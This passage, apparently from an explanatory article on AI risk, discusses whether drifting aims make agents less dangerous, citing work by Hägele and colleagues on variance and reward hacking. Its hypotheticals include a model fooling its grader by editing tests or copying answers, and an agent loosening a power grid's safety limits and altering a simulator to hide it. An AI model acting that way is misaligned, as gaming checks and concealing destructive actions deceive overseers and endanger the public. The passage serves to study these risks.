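A model with a constant aim can also produce varied results. If it always aims to fool its grader, it might edit the tests on one attempt and copy the answers on the next. Its programs would then fail in different ways, and the measure would count much of the error as variance.

If the aim drifts, a long plan becomes less dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and each moves the world one unit in some direction. Steps that all serve the same flawed goal move the world 10,000 units, while steps in random directions typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. The same arithmetic makes an adversarial change to an image much stronger than random noise. Random errors can still cause accidents, but they are unlikely to produce a plan as elaborate as loosening a power grid's safety limits and then altering the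 simulator to hide it.

This protection covers only searches the agent carries out itself. In best-of-n sampling, the search happens outside the model, and varied outputs help it find errors in the value model. The programs that evolved fooling images also made random changes, but they used a consistent rule to keep the best results. Reinforcement learning also selects consistently, even if the model is erratic at first. Hägele and colleagues therefore conclude that their results make reward hacking and badly chosen training goals relatively more important.

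The inconsistency may not last. Averaging several attempts reduced it in the experiments, although an agent can't average actions that it can't undo. Companies are also trying to build agents that stay on course through long tasks. If they succeed, an agent with a flawed aim will be able to pursue it steadily too.
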